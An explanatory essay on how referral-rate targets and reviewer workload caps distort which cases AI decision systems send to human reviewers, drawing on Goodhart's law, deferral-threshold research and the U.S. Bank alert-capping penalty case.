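# How referral-rate targets and workload limits distort what AI systems and organisations refer to humans

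## Why an AI system needs a rule for referring value questions, and how a target can spoil it

Suppose a company that runs a large discussion site deletes comments that break its rules, and the people who wrote them can appeal. An AI system decides most of the appeals and refers the rest, meaning that it hands them to a human reviewer to decide. Similar arrangements exist wherever software decides cases in bulk, from benefit claims to loan applications. The deployer, the organisation that installs and tunes the system, has to give it a rule for choosing which cases to refer. This rule, called the referral trigger, usually consists of a score and a threshold. The system computes a score for each appeal, which should rise with the need for a human decision, and refers the appeals that score above the threshold.

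An AI system can hardly do without a rule for when to refer a question to a human. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) ran a commercial decision model over 142,658 reader comments at $0.000025 each and about 120 a second, too fast for any staff of reviewers to keep up. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) observe in *Act or Escalate?* that an AI agent that always refers never reduces anyone's workload, while one that fails to refer when it is unsure spreads its errors at scale.

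Suppose the site receives 10,000 appeals a week and 600 of them score above the threshold, a referral rate of 6%. The reviewers have capacity for only 400. The deployer can hire more reviewers, let a queue build up, or raise the threshold until only 400 appeals pass. Raising the threshold is free and takes a minute, but the 200 appeals that drop out are still as contested as before. The threshold should mark where human judgement begins, but it now depends on how many reviewers are available, and it will have to go up again if two of them fall ill next week.

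A limit on review is not a mistake in itself, because a site with 400 places has to leave somebody out. The trouble starts when the deployer still assumes that only the referred appeals needed human review.

### When a value question is unsettled

Some appeals depend on facts, such as whether the writer made up the offending line or quoted it from a song. The system can look that up or ask. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents built on language models handle uncertainty, distinguishes such requests for clarification from deferral to an expert, because an agent that asks for clarification keeps control of the decision and only seeks missing information.

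Other appeals are still hard to decide once all the facts are known. For example, a member of a minority might use a slur for that minority as a joke, on a public page where other members find it degrading. Everybody agrees on who wrote what, but they disagree about whether the site should allow it.

A value question of this kind is unsettled to the extent that it has no agreed answer from the people or principles with authority over it. If the site's policy explicitly allows reclaimed slurs, the question is settled for the system, even if many users dislike the answer. If the policy doesn't cover them and the people who write it disagree, the question is unsettled. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that uncertainty about norms is the rational response to finding that people and theories conflict, which is a reason to take such disagreement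 seriously. The human in charge may also be uncertain. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the person who instructs an AI agent as unsure which considerations apply, how to weigh them, and what gaps the next case will expose. A referral therefore puts the question before someone entitled to answer it, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and there may not be one.

How unsettled a value question is can't be measured directly, so the usual proxy is human disagreement, meaning how close informed people come to an even split on a case. The comments Yadav uses come from a public dataset that records the fraction of raters who called each comment toxic. Yadav interprets a fraction near one half as "a contested value split, not a 50% chance of an objectively wrong action". The proxy is imperfect because raters can also split when some of them misread the comment,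 and a group of similar raters can agree on something that a wider public disputes.

Most triggers use the model's confidence, which is a different quantity again. In the framework of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the model estimates its chance of being right and refers the case if the estimate falls below a threshold, which depends on the costs of a review and of an error. In their content-moderation task, being "right" means matching the label that crowd workers gave to a Wikipedia comment. A model may be almost certain, correctly, that a comment will be labelled "toxic", even though four in ten of the people asked would have let it stand. The model does not refer the comment, because its chance of error is tiny.

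Yadav's data contain cases close to this. Where the model put the probability of toxicity at 0.97, an average of 49% of raters agreed. That average is weak evidence by itself, because it could come from a mixture of plainly toxic and plainly harmless comments, in which case it would reflect ordinary model error, not disagreement among raters. Individual comments are stronger evidence. In one, the writer sarcastically thanked someone for demonstrating the lack of a functioning brain. The model scored it at 0.96, and 59% of raters called it toxic. Yadav warns that a trigger based on raw confidence can miss the satire, coded language and reclaimed slurs that most need a human decision.

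Some evidence points the other way. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and the models referred between 68% and 100% of them. Part of this is general caution, since two of the six, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, refer ordinary tasks so readily that their fitted referral rate stays above half even at perfect accuracy. The smallest Qwen model gives clearer evidence. On ordinary tasks it tends to act on its own prediction once its accuracy passes about 56%, yet it referred 68% of the dilemmas while predicting 61% of them correctly. So at least this model seems to react to the dilemma itself, not only to how accurate its predictions are.

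By contrast, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that people often declined to choose when the considerations were closely balanced, while language models rarely did. The two studies' results may differ partly because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju explicitly offered the model the option of referral, in a separate question. In any case, an appeal about a tasteless joke is not labelled as a dilemma when the system receives it.

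### Goodhart's law

In 1970 economists at the Bank of England estimated a stable relationship between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending, since interest rates could apparently be used instead. Within a couple of years the relationship for broad money had broken down. Similar relationships failed in other countries, and almost everywhere the worst failure was in the measure the central bank had chosen as its guide. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of a 1975 conference paper, Goodhart (1984) turned this into a half-joking law that a pattern that has held in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

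The social scientist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law from public statistics. In Campbell (2011), a reprint of an essay from the 1970s, he argues that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. Police departments under pressure to solve a higher share of crimes showed both effects. Officers corrupted the figure by failing to record complaints they had not solved. They also distorted the justice process by rewarding burglars with lighter sentences for confessing to further burglaries, some of which the burglars had probably not committed. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*, an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities.

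The discussion site's referral rate is such a measure. As long as the deployer leaves the score and the threshold alone, a rise from 6% to 9% suggests that something has changed, perhaps that a bitter election has brought in more contested appeals. But if the deployer adopts a referral-rate target, a share or number of referrals set in advance, and tunes the threshold to meet it, the rate no longer shows such changes. With a target of 4%, it will be 4% both in a quiet week and during the election. The other half of Campbell's law also applies, because the target changes which appeals a human sees.

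Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term Goodhart effect for a collapse, under optimisation, of the link between a goal and the measure that stands in for it. Their basic model could almost be a description of a referral trigger: someone who cannot observe the goal accepts whatever scores above a cutoff on a proxy. They distinguish four forms, which on the discussion site would look like this:

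- Regressional: the score is part unsettledness and part noise, so some of the appeals above a high threshold owe their place to the noise.
- Extremal: a quota pushes the threshold into a range where nobody has tested the score, and up there it may track something else, such as sheer profanity.
- Causal: the deployer acts on the score itself, for instance by retraining the model to report more confidence, and referrals fall while people disagree as much as before.
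- Adversarial: someone with other aims learns the rule, as when appellants find the phrases that get them a human, or a manager with a bonus at stake relabels referrals as "technical checks".

A deployer who only raises the threshold runs into the first two forms. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional form unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it need not be severe. With mild noise, the appeals above a stricter threshold are still more contested on average than those above a looser one, and precision, the share of referred cases that needed referral, may even rise. But the deployer no longer refers the appeals just below the stricter threshold. Each contested one is a miss, a case that should have gone to a person and did not. A dashboard that covers only referred cases will leave out these misses and look better than before.

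How badly a measure fails among the highest scores depends on its noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple case in which the measure equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than hugely deserving cases, then among the highest scores a higher score goes with a *lower* value of the goal. A site that referred only the few highest-scoring appeals would then be referring mostly appeals whose scores were inflated by error. The deployer would have to check whether a given moderation score behaves this way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the extremal form of Goodhart's law is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply once selection leaves the typical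 range.

### Referrals, hours and money

The unit in which deployers state a target affects which cases lose out. In Campbell's best illustration, a Soviet nail factory made its largest nails when planners judged it by weight and its smallest when they judged it by the number of items. In employment offices, staff rushed their interviews when managers rated them by cases handled, and concentrated on applicants who were easy to place when managers rated them by people placed.

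A cap on the number of referrals counts every case equally, however long it takes to review. A ten-second check and an afternoon's argument about satire each use one place. The deployer therefore has no reason to avoid slow cases, and if the score is reasonably accurate, the places go to the appeals that score highest. The harm falls on appeals that score just below the cutoff, and it grows when contested appeals come in a burst, because the cap stays the same. The cap also makes it tempting to redefine what counts as one referral, for example by counting forty related appeals as one.

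Reviewer hours measure the work of review more accurately, and harder cases use more of them. An open value question is likely to take longer than a routine one, because the reviewer may have to consult colleagues or look for precedents that do not exist. A deployer who wants as many referrals as possible from a fixed number of hours will therefore favour quick cases and drop contested ones first. If the deployer leaves the referral trigger unchanged, the pressure falls on the reviewers, who can meet the target by deciding faster.

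When the target is a sum of money, the comparison between cases also has to include the cost of mistakes. The sensible way to spend a review budget is to refer the cases with the highest decision risk, which is the expected cost of letting the automatic decision stand, given a stated price for each kind of error. Which cases those are depends heavily on who sets the prices. Wrongly restoring a threat may bring the site a lawsuit, while wrongly deleting a joke costs it almost nothing, though the deletion may matter a good deal to the person who made the joke. With such prices, an appeal can divide people evenly and still not be worth a reviewer's wage. Yadav makes the same point about the threshold, calling the right one a contested value judgement rather than an engineering constant. A finance department that sets the threshold to fit a budget has made that judgement, probably without noticing.

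### What human gatekeepers can show

AI systems began hearing appeals only recently, and deployers seldom publish how they tune their thresholds. Organisations with human gatekeepers, who decide which cases go on to an investigator or a specialist, have run referral rules under targets for decades and have left records. U.S. Bank capped its fraud and money-laundering alerts to fit the number of its investigators. Midwives and family doctors decide every day whom to refer, under pressure from workload and payment. Bevan and Hood, who studied the English health service in the 2000s, describe a regime of targets backed by "an element of terror". They say it rested on the assumptions that a part can stand for the whole and that gaming does not matter. They examine reported successes as well as gaming, so the record is not all failure.

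The comparison between these organisations and AI holds best for the deployer. A bank with too few investigators and a platform with too few reviewers face the same shortage, and both can hide it by adjusting the rule that creates the work. The comparison holds less well for the gatekeepers. A tired doctor or an anxious police officer bends a rule case by case, for personal reasons, whereas a fixed threshold changes only when someone changes it, and the change is recorded if anybody keeps a log. However, the new threshold applies to every case at once, with no colleague who goes on referring cases as before.

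The more serious limit is that most of the cases these gatekeepers refer depend on a fact or on a breach of a known rule, such as whether the money came from crime or whether the patient has the disease. Those facts often come out later, through a prosecution or a return to hospital, and an auditor can then count the misses. When a value question is wrongly withheld, the joke stays deleted, its author gives up, and no later event proves that a person should have looked. Records from banks and hospitals can therefore show that targets move thresholds, and sometimes how many cases were lost as a result, but not how many unsettled value questions would be lost. That loss could be smaller, or it could be much larger, because the complaints and scandals that eventually exposed the banks and hospitals would be slower to come.

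## What changes when a threshold is set by a quota

A deployer can set a threshold by weighing the effort of a review against the harm of an error, or by counting how many reviews the staff can do. Both methods apply a cutoff to the same score, so they may select exactly the same cases in an ordinary month, but they select different ones when the incoming cases change.

### A threshold based on costs

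Let p be the system's estimate of its chance of deciding an appeal rightly, c_l the cost of a human review and c_w the cost of a wrong decision. A system that decides alone is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. A referral costs c_l. Referral is the cheaper option when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to

p < 1 − c_l/c_w

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $20, the threshold is 0.75, so the site refers every appeal that the system has less than a 75% chance of getting right. Because p measures confidence, a stricter trigger, which refers fewer appeals, has a lower threshold on p.

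DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost if p is accurate and a correct automatic decision costs nothing. If p overstates the system's accuracy by ten percentage points throughout, a threshold of 0.75 works like one of 0.65, and the site refers too few appeals. The formula doesn't include the number of appeals, so when appeals increase during an election, the threshold stays at 0.75 and referrals go up.

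The derivation also assumes that reviewers are always right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) drops that assumption for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If the reviewer errs with probability r_H, a review is worthwhile only when p < 1 − r_H − c_l/c_w. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives an equivalent threshold for a small language model that can hand its task to a larger but still fallible one. On the discussion site, a reviewer who errs one time in ten would lower the threshold from 0.75 to 0.65.

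This correction gives an odd result for value questions. Suppose informed people split evenly over the joke with the slur, and "right" means whatever a randomly chosen one of them would decide. The system and the reviewer then have the same chance of being right, so p and r_H are both 0.5 and the threshold drops to 0.25. The site would never refer the appeal, precisely because it is so contested. The purpose of referring such a question is to have somebody with authority answer it, and c_w omits that benefit unless the deployer includes a penalty for letting software settle what nobody authorised it to settle.

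### A threshold based on a quota

Under a quota, the deployer starts from a referral rate r and picks the threshold that produces it. For r = 6%, the deployer sorts the month's appeals by p and refers the lowest 6%.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the best policy is to refer cases whose expected loss is above a cutoff, whether each referral carries a set penalty or a quota limits the referral rate. The cutoff equals the penalty if there is one, while under a quota it is a percentile of the expected losses of the cases that have come in. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with solving both versions in 1957. It explains that a capped rate suits situations where nobody can set a precise penalty for a referral and the bottleneck is how fast people can process them.

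So a quota doesn't have to change how cases are ranked. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) reaches a similar result for yes-or-no decisions with reviewers who are always right. Under a fixed budget, the best policy is to review the cases whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, whatever the mix of cases. The mix only affects how far from 0.5 the reviewers get before the budget runs out.

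That distance can decide whether a person's appeal gets a human review. At $5 a review and $20 an error, an appeal with p = 0.70 is worth referring in any month. Under a 6% quota, it goes to a reviewer in a quiet month, when the lowest 6% of appeals reach up to p = 0.80. In the election month they reach only to 0.62, so the system decides the appeal alone, and its author loses a human review because other people filed harder appeals. In a very quiet month, reviewers receive appeals that the system would almost certainly have got right, because the quota still requires 600 referrals. Making the quota a ceiling instead of an exact target avoids that waste but doesn't help the author in the election month.

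Ties show even more clearly that a case's referral depends on other cases. Some scores take only a few values, such as the share of 20 sampled answers that agree, so many cases can tie. Suppose 400 appeals lie beyond the cutoff and another 1,000 sit exactly on it, with 200 places left after the 400 are referred. The optimal policy of Franc and colleagues then refers tied appeals at random, each with a probability of one in five. Two identical appeals can therefore get different treatment on the same day without anyone having made a mistake.

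Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, build this competition into a system for fraud alerts. The system assigns all the alerts in a batch together, dividing them among a classifier and nine simulated analysts, each with their own workload limit. An alert goes to an analyst only if reviewing another alert wouldn't be a better use of the analyst's time. On average the method cut the cost of errors by 8.4%, so making cases compete for reviewers has a benefit when reviewers are scarce.

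### The shadow price of a place

The cost rule can take account of scarcity too. Suppose more appeals pass the cost test than the reviewers can handle. Reviewing one appeal now means not reviewing another, so a referral costs c_l plus whatever the lost place was worth. Economists call that extra amount a shadow price, usually written λ. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), on a system that labels online-shopping data, uses one to ration an expensive AI model, and defines it simply as the penalty for spending one more unit of a limited budget. For human review the rule becomes

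p < 1 − (c_l + λ)/c_w

where λ is just high enough for the referrals to fit. With spare capacity it is zero. If the site has to move its threshold from 0.75 to 0.60, λ is $3. An appeal right at the new cutoff has a 40% chance of a wrong decision, which costs $8 in expectation, and a review would have cost $5. One more place would save the site $3.

A threshold alone cannot choose between cases that gain equally from referral. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) constructs an example in which every case gains equally. The threshold rule refers none of them, although referring a random share would stay within the budget and cause fewer errors. A lottery among the cases at the cutoff fixes this.

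The best argument for letting capacity move the threshold comes from *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). Lykouris and Weng cite 2023 figures for Facebook that work out to four million posts a month for each reviewer, so somebody has to choose which posts people review. They criticise fixed thresholds for ignoring changes in the number of posts and staff. The queue overflows at busy times, and at quiet times reviewers sit idle while the system makes mistakes they could have prevented. Their rule refers a post when the expected harm of leaving it to the system outweighs the delay that referring it would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting.

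*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show how far a shadow price can move a threshold. A language model answers queries or refers them to an expert who is always right. The penalty is 2 for an error and 0.25 for a review, and each referral also carries a shadow price for the waiting it causes later. When the expert clears each query before the next one arrives, the threshold is 0.875 and 99% of answers are correct. When the expert finishes a query in only one round out of five, the average threshold falls to 0.266 and accuracy to 77%. A threshold of 0.266 implies a shadow price of about 1.2, nearly five times the penalty for the review itself. The algorithm provably comes close to the best possible policy, so most of the 22-point drop in accuracy is due to the slow expert and could not be recovered by choosing a better threshold.

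A stricter trigger can therefore be the right response to a shortage, but the cases it leaves unreferred shouldn't be treated as settled. With λ at $3, the appeals that stay with the system include some with p above 0.75, which aren't worth a review at any staffing level, and some with p between 0.60 and 0.75, which the site would pay to have reviewed if it had the staff. If the records mark both as "decided automatically", a later reader may conclude that neither group needed human review. Even the appeals above 0.75 shouldn't be called settled, because a question can still be open when a mistake about it would cost little.

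The classifier may also perform worse on the appeals in that middle band than a deployer expects. Some training methods let a classifier specialise in the cases it will keep and ignore its mistakes on those it will refer. Alves and colleagues advise against this, because such a classifier performs worst on the cases that come back to it when reviewers are unavailable. Lonkar is stricter, requiring a threshold to meet both the capacity cap and maximum error rates for critical items. If no threshold meets them all, the system doesn't qualify to run unattended.

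### The same quota in a harder month

Suppose the site receives 10,000 appeals in a month, and 400 of them are unsettled. The trigger refers 80% of these and 3% of the other 9,600, for a total of 320 + 288 = 608 appeals. It misses 80 unsettled appeals and has a precision of 53%. The site has enough reviewers for 608 appeals and adopts that number as its target.

Then new kinds of appeal arrive, such as appeals about AI-generated pictures of politicians, and the number of unsettled appeals rises to 1,000 while the total stays at 10,000. If the trigger detects the new kinds as reliably as the old, the old threshold would refer 1,070 appeals, made up of 800 unsettled appeals and 270 others. To keep referrals at 608, the deployer makes the trigger stricter until it refers only 50% of the unsettled appeals (500) and 1.2% of the rest (108).

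| | Unsettled | Referred | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 400 | 608 | 80 | 53% |
| Harder month, old threshold | 1,000 | 1,070 | 200 | 75% |
| Harder month, held at 608 | 1,000 | 608 | 500 | 82% |
| Harder month, held at 608, perfect score | 1,000 | 608 | 392 | 100% |

Misses rise from 80 to 500, while precision rises from 53% to 82%. A manager who sees only the referred appeals would conclude that the trigger had improved. The reviewers would probably agree, since they now waste less time on straightforward cases.

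The old threshold would have produced 200 of the 500 misses anyway. The quota adds the other 300 by removing 462 appeals from the referral list. About 65% of those 462 are unsettled, compared with only 53% of the appeals that reached a reviewer in the ordinary month. The appeals the site now turns away are therefore more likely to need a human than the ones it used to accept.

The 50% and 1.2% are assumptions about the score, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. Cutting the list from 1,070 to 608 by lottery would miss about 545 unsettled appeals. A perfect score would fill all 608 places with unsettled appeals and still miss 392, so it would recover only 108 of the 500 misses. Catching the rest would require more reviewers.

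Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, find the same pattern when reviewers choose their own threshold. In their mathematical model, people check AI drafts for errors, and every minute spent on one draft delays the others in the queue. When risky drafts became more common but the number of incoming tasks stayed constant, the model's penalty for the delay caused by each minute of review roughly tripled. The error risk at which a check became worthwhile rose from 0.106 to 0.329, and the drafts that were still checked got less time. By their formula, a draft with a 50% risk of error would receive about 46 minutes before the change and 13 after it. Reviewers who want to minimise the combined penalty for errors and delay will therefore check less when more drafts need checking, which Bartolucci and Vivo stress is not carelessness or bias.

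### Caps on cases and caps on hours

The limit of 608 applies to the number of cases, but Lonkar also gives a version that limits total review time. The shadow price λ is then per hour, and a case that takes h hours qualifies when p < 1 − (c_l + λh)/c_w. Longer cases must therefore be worth proportionally more to qualify.

Suppose the site has 100 reviewer hours. Reviewing a quick appeal takes six minutes and avoids 1 unit of harm, while reviewing a long one takes an hour and avoids 6 units. An hour of review therefore avoids 10 units of harm if spent on quick appeals and 6 if spent on a long one, so the deployer should refer the quick appeals first and use any remaining time for the long ones. If 700 quick appeals come in, they take 70 hours, which leaves time for 30 long ones.

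If the limit is instead 100 cases, a hundred long appeals yield 600 units and a hundred quick ones yield 100, so the long appeals go first. This reverses the order, even though the appeals and their values are the same. A manager who converts the budget from cases to hours may therefore change which appeals go first while regarding the conversion as bookkeeping.

Preferring quick appeals under an hours limit makes sense if the values are right, but the 6 units assigned to a long appeal is a guess, and probably a low one. An appeal about reclaimed slurs takes an hour because the reviewers have no precedent for it. Once they set one, it may decide nine later appeals worth a unit each, which raises the first appeal's value from 6 to 15. A hundred hours of long appeals would then yield 1,500 units, against 1,000 for quick ones. The ranking reverses once a long appeal is worth more than 10 units.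 The site's software logs minutes automatically, but hardly anybody measures the value of a precedent, so an hours limit will tend to favour appeals that take little time to review.

Lykouris and Weng identify a related omission in content moderation algorithms. A rule that weighs each post only by the harm at stake ignores how a reviewer's verdict could improve the system's decisions about later posts. Their model does let review times vary, since a text may be quicker to check than a video. Saketos and colleagues assume that review time doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but they note the likely complication that the queries with the lowest model confidence may also be the hardest for the expert.

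A cap on cases doesn't stop the deployer from shortening each review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the condition for proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs and C the reviewer time available. It cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. After promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. Similarly, a site could report 608 referrals every month while its reviewers spent half as long on each.

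### Why more data will not reveal the misses

Reviewers produce a verdict on every appeal they see, and engineers can retrain the model on those verdicts to try to correct its mistakes. But reviewers see only the appeals that the trigger sends them, so the model can't be retrained on verdicts for the rest.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge releases them. Detained defendants have no such outcome, and those released are not a random sample of all defendants. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) defines the problem generally as not observing outcomes under one of the possible decisions. With a referral trigger, the outcome is unobserved when the case is left with the system.

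In the harder month, the reviewers label 608 appeals and find that 500 are unsettled. Their labels would be the same whether the other 9,392 appeals contained no unsettled ones, 500 or 5,000. Retraining on the 608 can teach the model to tell contested from plain appeals among the kinds that the trigger already refers. It can't correct the score of a new kind of appeal that never reaches a reviewer, unless the deployer also has people review a sample of the unreferred appeals. Shaikh calls "confidently wrong" predictions the main way such systems fail, and these are the cases least likely to come near the threshold in any month.

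Saketos and colleagues show how an algorithm can stop collecting the labels that would correct it. One algorithm they tested relied on the average of the labels it had received at each level of confidence. If the first few labels at some level happened to be favourable, it stopped referring queries at that level, received no more labels for it, and so could not correct its estimate. On one set of mathematics problems, 100 runs of this algorithm referred anywhere from 15% to 31% of the queries. Their excess loss over the best policy ranged from 11 to 10,658, with a wrong answer counted as 1. The runs that referred least tended to do worst. Tight capacity also reduces the number of labels collected. In the paper's simulations, a hundredfold rise in the penalty for waiting cut the expert labels from about 25,000 to 11,000 over 50,000 rounds.

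The problem is still current. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) traces it to the data for judging a new system, which come from the decision process that the system is meant to improve. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method uses differences between human decision-makers. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would hold, which supplies some of the missing outcomes. A single threshold lacks this variation. A quota that moves the threshold creates some, because appeals with p between 0.62 and 0.80 get labels in quiet months but not in busy ones. However, those labels come from months before the new kinds of appeal arrived.

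For value questions, even the labels that exist can mislead, because a verdict of "delete" doesn't show whether the reviewer found the appeal easy or could have gone either way. Lonkar recommends that annotators record the ambiguity when a document is irreducibly ambiguous, rather than invent a single answer. Without such a record, if one reviewer handles all the jokes about slurs and always deletes them, the retrained model will become confident about those jokes and stop referring them, even though readers are still as divided over them as before.

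## U.S. Bank: fraud and laundering alerts capped to fit the number of investigators

Deployers usually can't tell what they miss by setting a stricter threshold, but U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, could. From 2007 to 2012 its staff investigated samples of the cases that fell just outside its limits, and about half of those sampled in the last full year of testing needed a report to the government. The bank stopped the sampling but kept the limits. The main public record of the case is *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers the country's rules against money laundering.

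### Alerts and suspicious activity reports

American banks must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on any transaction of $5,000 or more that they know or suspect involves criminal money or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. The duty also covers transactions with no apparent lawful purpose, if the bank can find no reasonable explanation after examining the facts. A bank normally has 30 days to file. Police and prosecutors use the reports to open investigations and find further suspects in existing ones.

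Banks don't have enough staff to read every transaction, so software monitors transactions and raises an alert when an account looks unusual. An investigator then examines the account and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). An alert is a referral from software to a person, and a SAR is a second referral, from the bank to the government.

U.S. Bank monitored transactions with a commercial system called SearchSpace. The *Complaint* (2018) by the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York describes two tools within SearchSpace. Security Blanket scored each month's activity by how unusual it was for the customer, added up the scores for each account, and raised alerts on the accounts with the highest totals. The other tool, Queries, used 22 rules to search the same data for particular signs of suspicious activity.

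### How the caps worked

On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set Security Blanket to raise a fixed number of alerts a month instead of one for every account above a certain score. Under this quota rule, an account with a high score could go unexamined simply because enough other accounts scored higher. The number was 1,500 in 2004, and by 2009 the bank had cut it to 500, although the bank had grown. It also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts.

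Another rule stopped Queries from raising a new alert on an account for 90 days after a Query had raised one, however suspicious the later activity looked and whether or not the earlier alert had led to a SAR. The rule blocked alerts about new matters as well as repeat alerts about the same matter, though only the latter made some sense to block. A 2013 review of three Queries concluded that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

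Even an alert didn't guarantee a review. When the bank checked its monitoring of wire transfers in June 2013, the system had raised alerts on more than 57,000 customers, some of them possibly counted twice, and staff had reviewed fewer than 100.

The bank capped alerts because it had too few investigators to review more. For much of the period it had between 25 and 30. As late as 2012, with over $340 billion in assets, it had 30 by FinCEN's count and 32 by the U.S. Attorney's. It paid them less than its competitors did, and competitors kept hiring them away. An employee wrote in internal notes that the number of Query alerts the bank worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels" and called this "a risk item."

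In December 2009 the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering program warned the chief compliance officer that the staff were "stretched dangerously thin". The officer projected that alerts would rise by 47% and inquiries from law enforcement by 123%, and in April 2010 asked to discuss hiring. According to FinCEN, the chief compliance officer instead limited the monitoring to what the existing staff could handle.

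### What the samples below the line showed

In its below-threshold tests, the bank had investigators review a sample of the Query alerts that nobody would otherwise have looked at because they fell immediately below the limits. In November 2011, bank staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions in these samples over the past year had led to a SAR. The U.S. Attorney gives a range of 30% to 80% for the same year.

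A rough comparison of costs suggests that the limits were too strict. A bank that wilfully fails to file a SAR faces a penalty of up to $25,000, or more if the transaction was larger. Suppose the government would discover one missing report in ten. If an alert had a 50% chance of needing a SAR, leaving it unexamined would cost the bank up to 0.5 × 0.1 × $25,000 = $1,250 on average. Unless an investigation cost more than that, the limits were too strict even for a bank that cared only about penalties.

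The 50% came from a sample of the highest-scoring cases among those the bank had rejected, and the share of suspicious accounts should fall further down the list. Suppose 100,000 accounts lie below the line in a month, and SARs are needed for half of the top 1,000, 10% of the next 4,000 and 0.1% of the other 95,000. The bank would then be missing 500 + 400 + 95 = 995 reports, or about 1% of the accounts below the line, whereas applying the 50% to all of them would give 50,000. The line would still be badly placed, because the bank could recover half of the missing reports by examining only the top 1,000 accounts below it.

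The bank's real figures also fall as the reviews move away from the Query limits, although they don't all measure the same thing. A consultant the bank hired in 2014 to study the caps counted an account as "productive or potentially productive" if its activity had no evident explanation. The bank later reran its monitoring over past transactions, known as a look-back.

| Cases reviewed | What counted as a hit | Share of hits |
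|---|---|---|
| Sample just below the Query limits, year to November 2011 | SAR filed | 50% |
| 68 accounts that Queries flagged in 2013 but the limits excluded | Productive or potentially productive | 38% |
| 97 accounts below the Security Blanket limit | Productive or potentially productive | 22% |
| 24,179 alerts from the look-backs | SAR filed | 9% |

The look-back alerts include some from high-risk customers and from money transfers that the bank had never monitored, so the 9% does not reflect the effect of the caps alone. It does show that a wider search can have a much lower rate than the 50% found near the alert cutoff.

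The limits on the Queries probably did more harm than the limit on Security Blanket. The consultant estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more SARs between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the Security Blanket limit at 1,000 alerts a month instead of reducing it to 500. The higher limit would have added at most 16,500 alerts over those 33 months, so at least 3.4% of the extra alerts would have led to a SAR. At 3.4%, the calculation above puts the expected penalty for ignoring an alert at about $85, which may well be less than the cost of an investigation. If the bank had time for a few more alerts, it should have raised the limits on the Queries first.

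Sampling just below an alert limit also can't reveal cases that the system never scores. U.S. Bank let people without an account send money through Western Union at its branches, but left their transfers out of SearchSpace. In 2012 the bank handled 1.1 million Western Union transfers worth $582 million, about half of them for non-customers. Branch employees referred some of the non-customers' transfers on internal forms, but the anti-money-laundering department didn't investigate these referrals until June 2013. A later review of six months of transfers produced 431 SARs, a fifth of all the late reports.

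### The end of the tests

Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds after seeing the test results, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped testing because the tests kept exposing a problem it was not fixing. The program's officer had pointed out in 2009 that a regulator could easily argue that the bank should respond to the tests by investigating more alerts.

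The bank also kept the caps secret from its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had warned it several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. When new officials took over the program in 2012, their predecessors told them that regulators knew about the practice and had at least tacitly approved it. In 2013 employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps among the program's weaknesses, but the chief compliance officer deleted those references.

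An independent check of SearchSpace might have uncovered the caps earlier. The OCC recommended one in 2010, but the manager who ran the system wrote the reviews and asked a colleague to sign them. The manager told the colleague that outside auditors would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

Questions from the OCC led the bank's chief risk officer to bring in outside lawyers in June 2014, and the bank began to deal with the caps. FinCEN attributes 1,528 late SARs, on more than $318 million of suspicious activity, to the suppression of alerts. Of these, 987 come from look-backs over periods between July 2012 and June 2014, when caps were in force. The other 541 come from a separate review of Queries for September 2015 to February 2016, after the bank had started lifting the caps. The safer figure for reports delayed by the caps in the periods reviewed is therefore 987. Even that figure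 includes some reports that resulted from wider coverage by the bank's Queries, but the look-backs covered only certain six-month periods, and the caps had lasted at least five years. In all, the look-backs led to 2,121 late SARs on more than $700 million.

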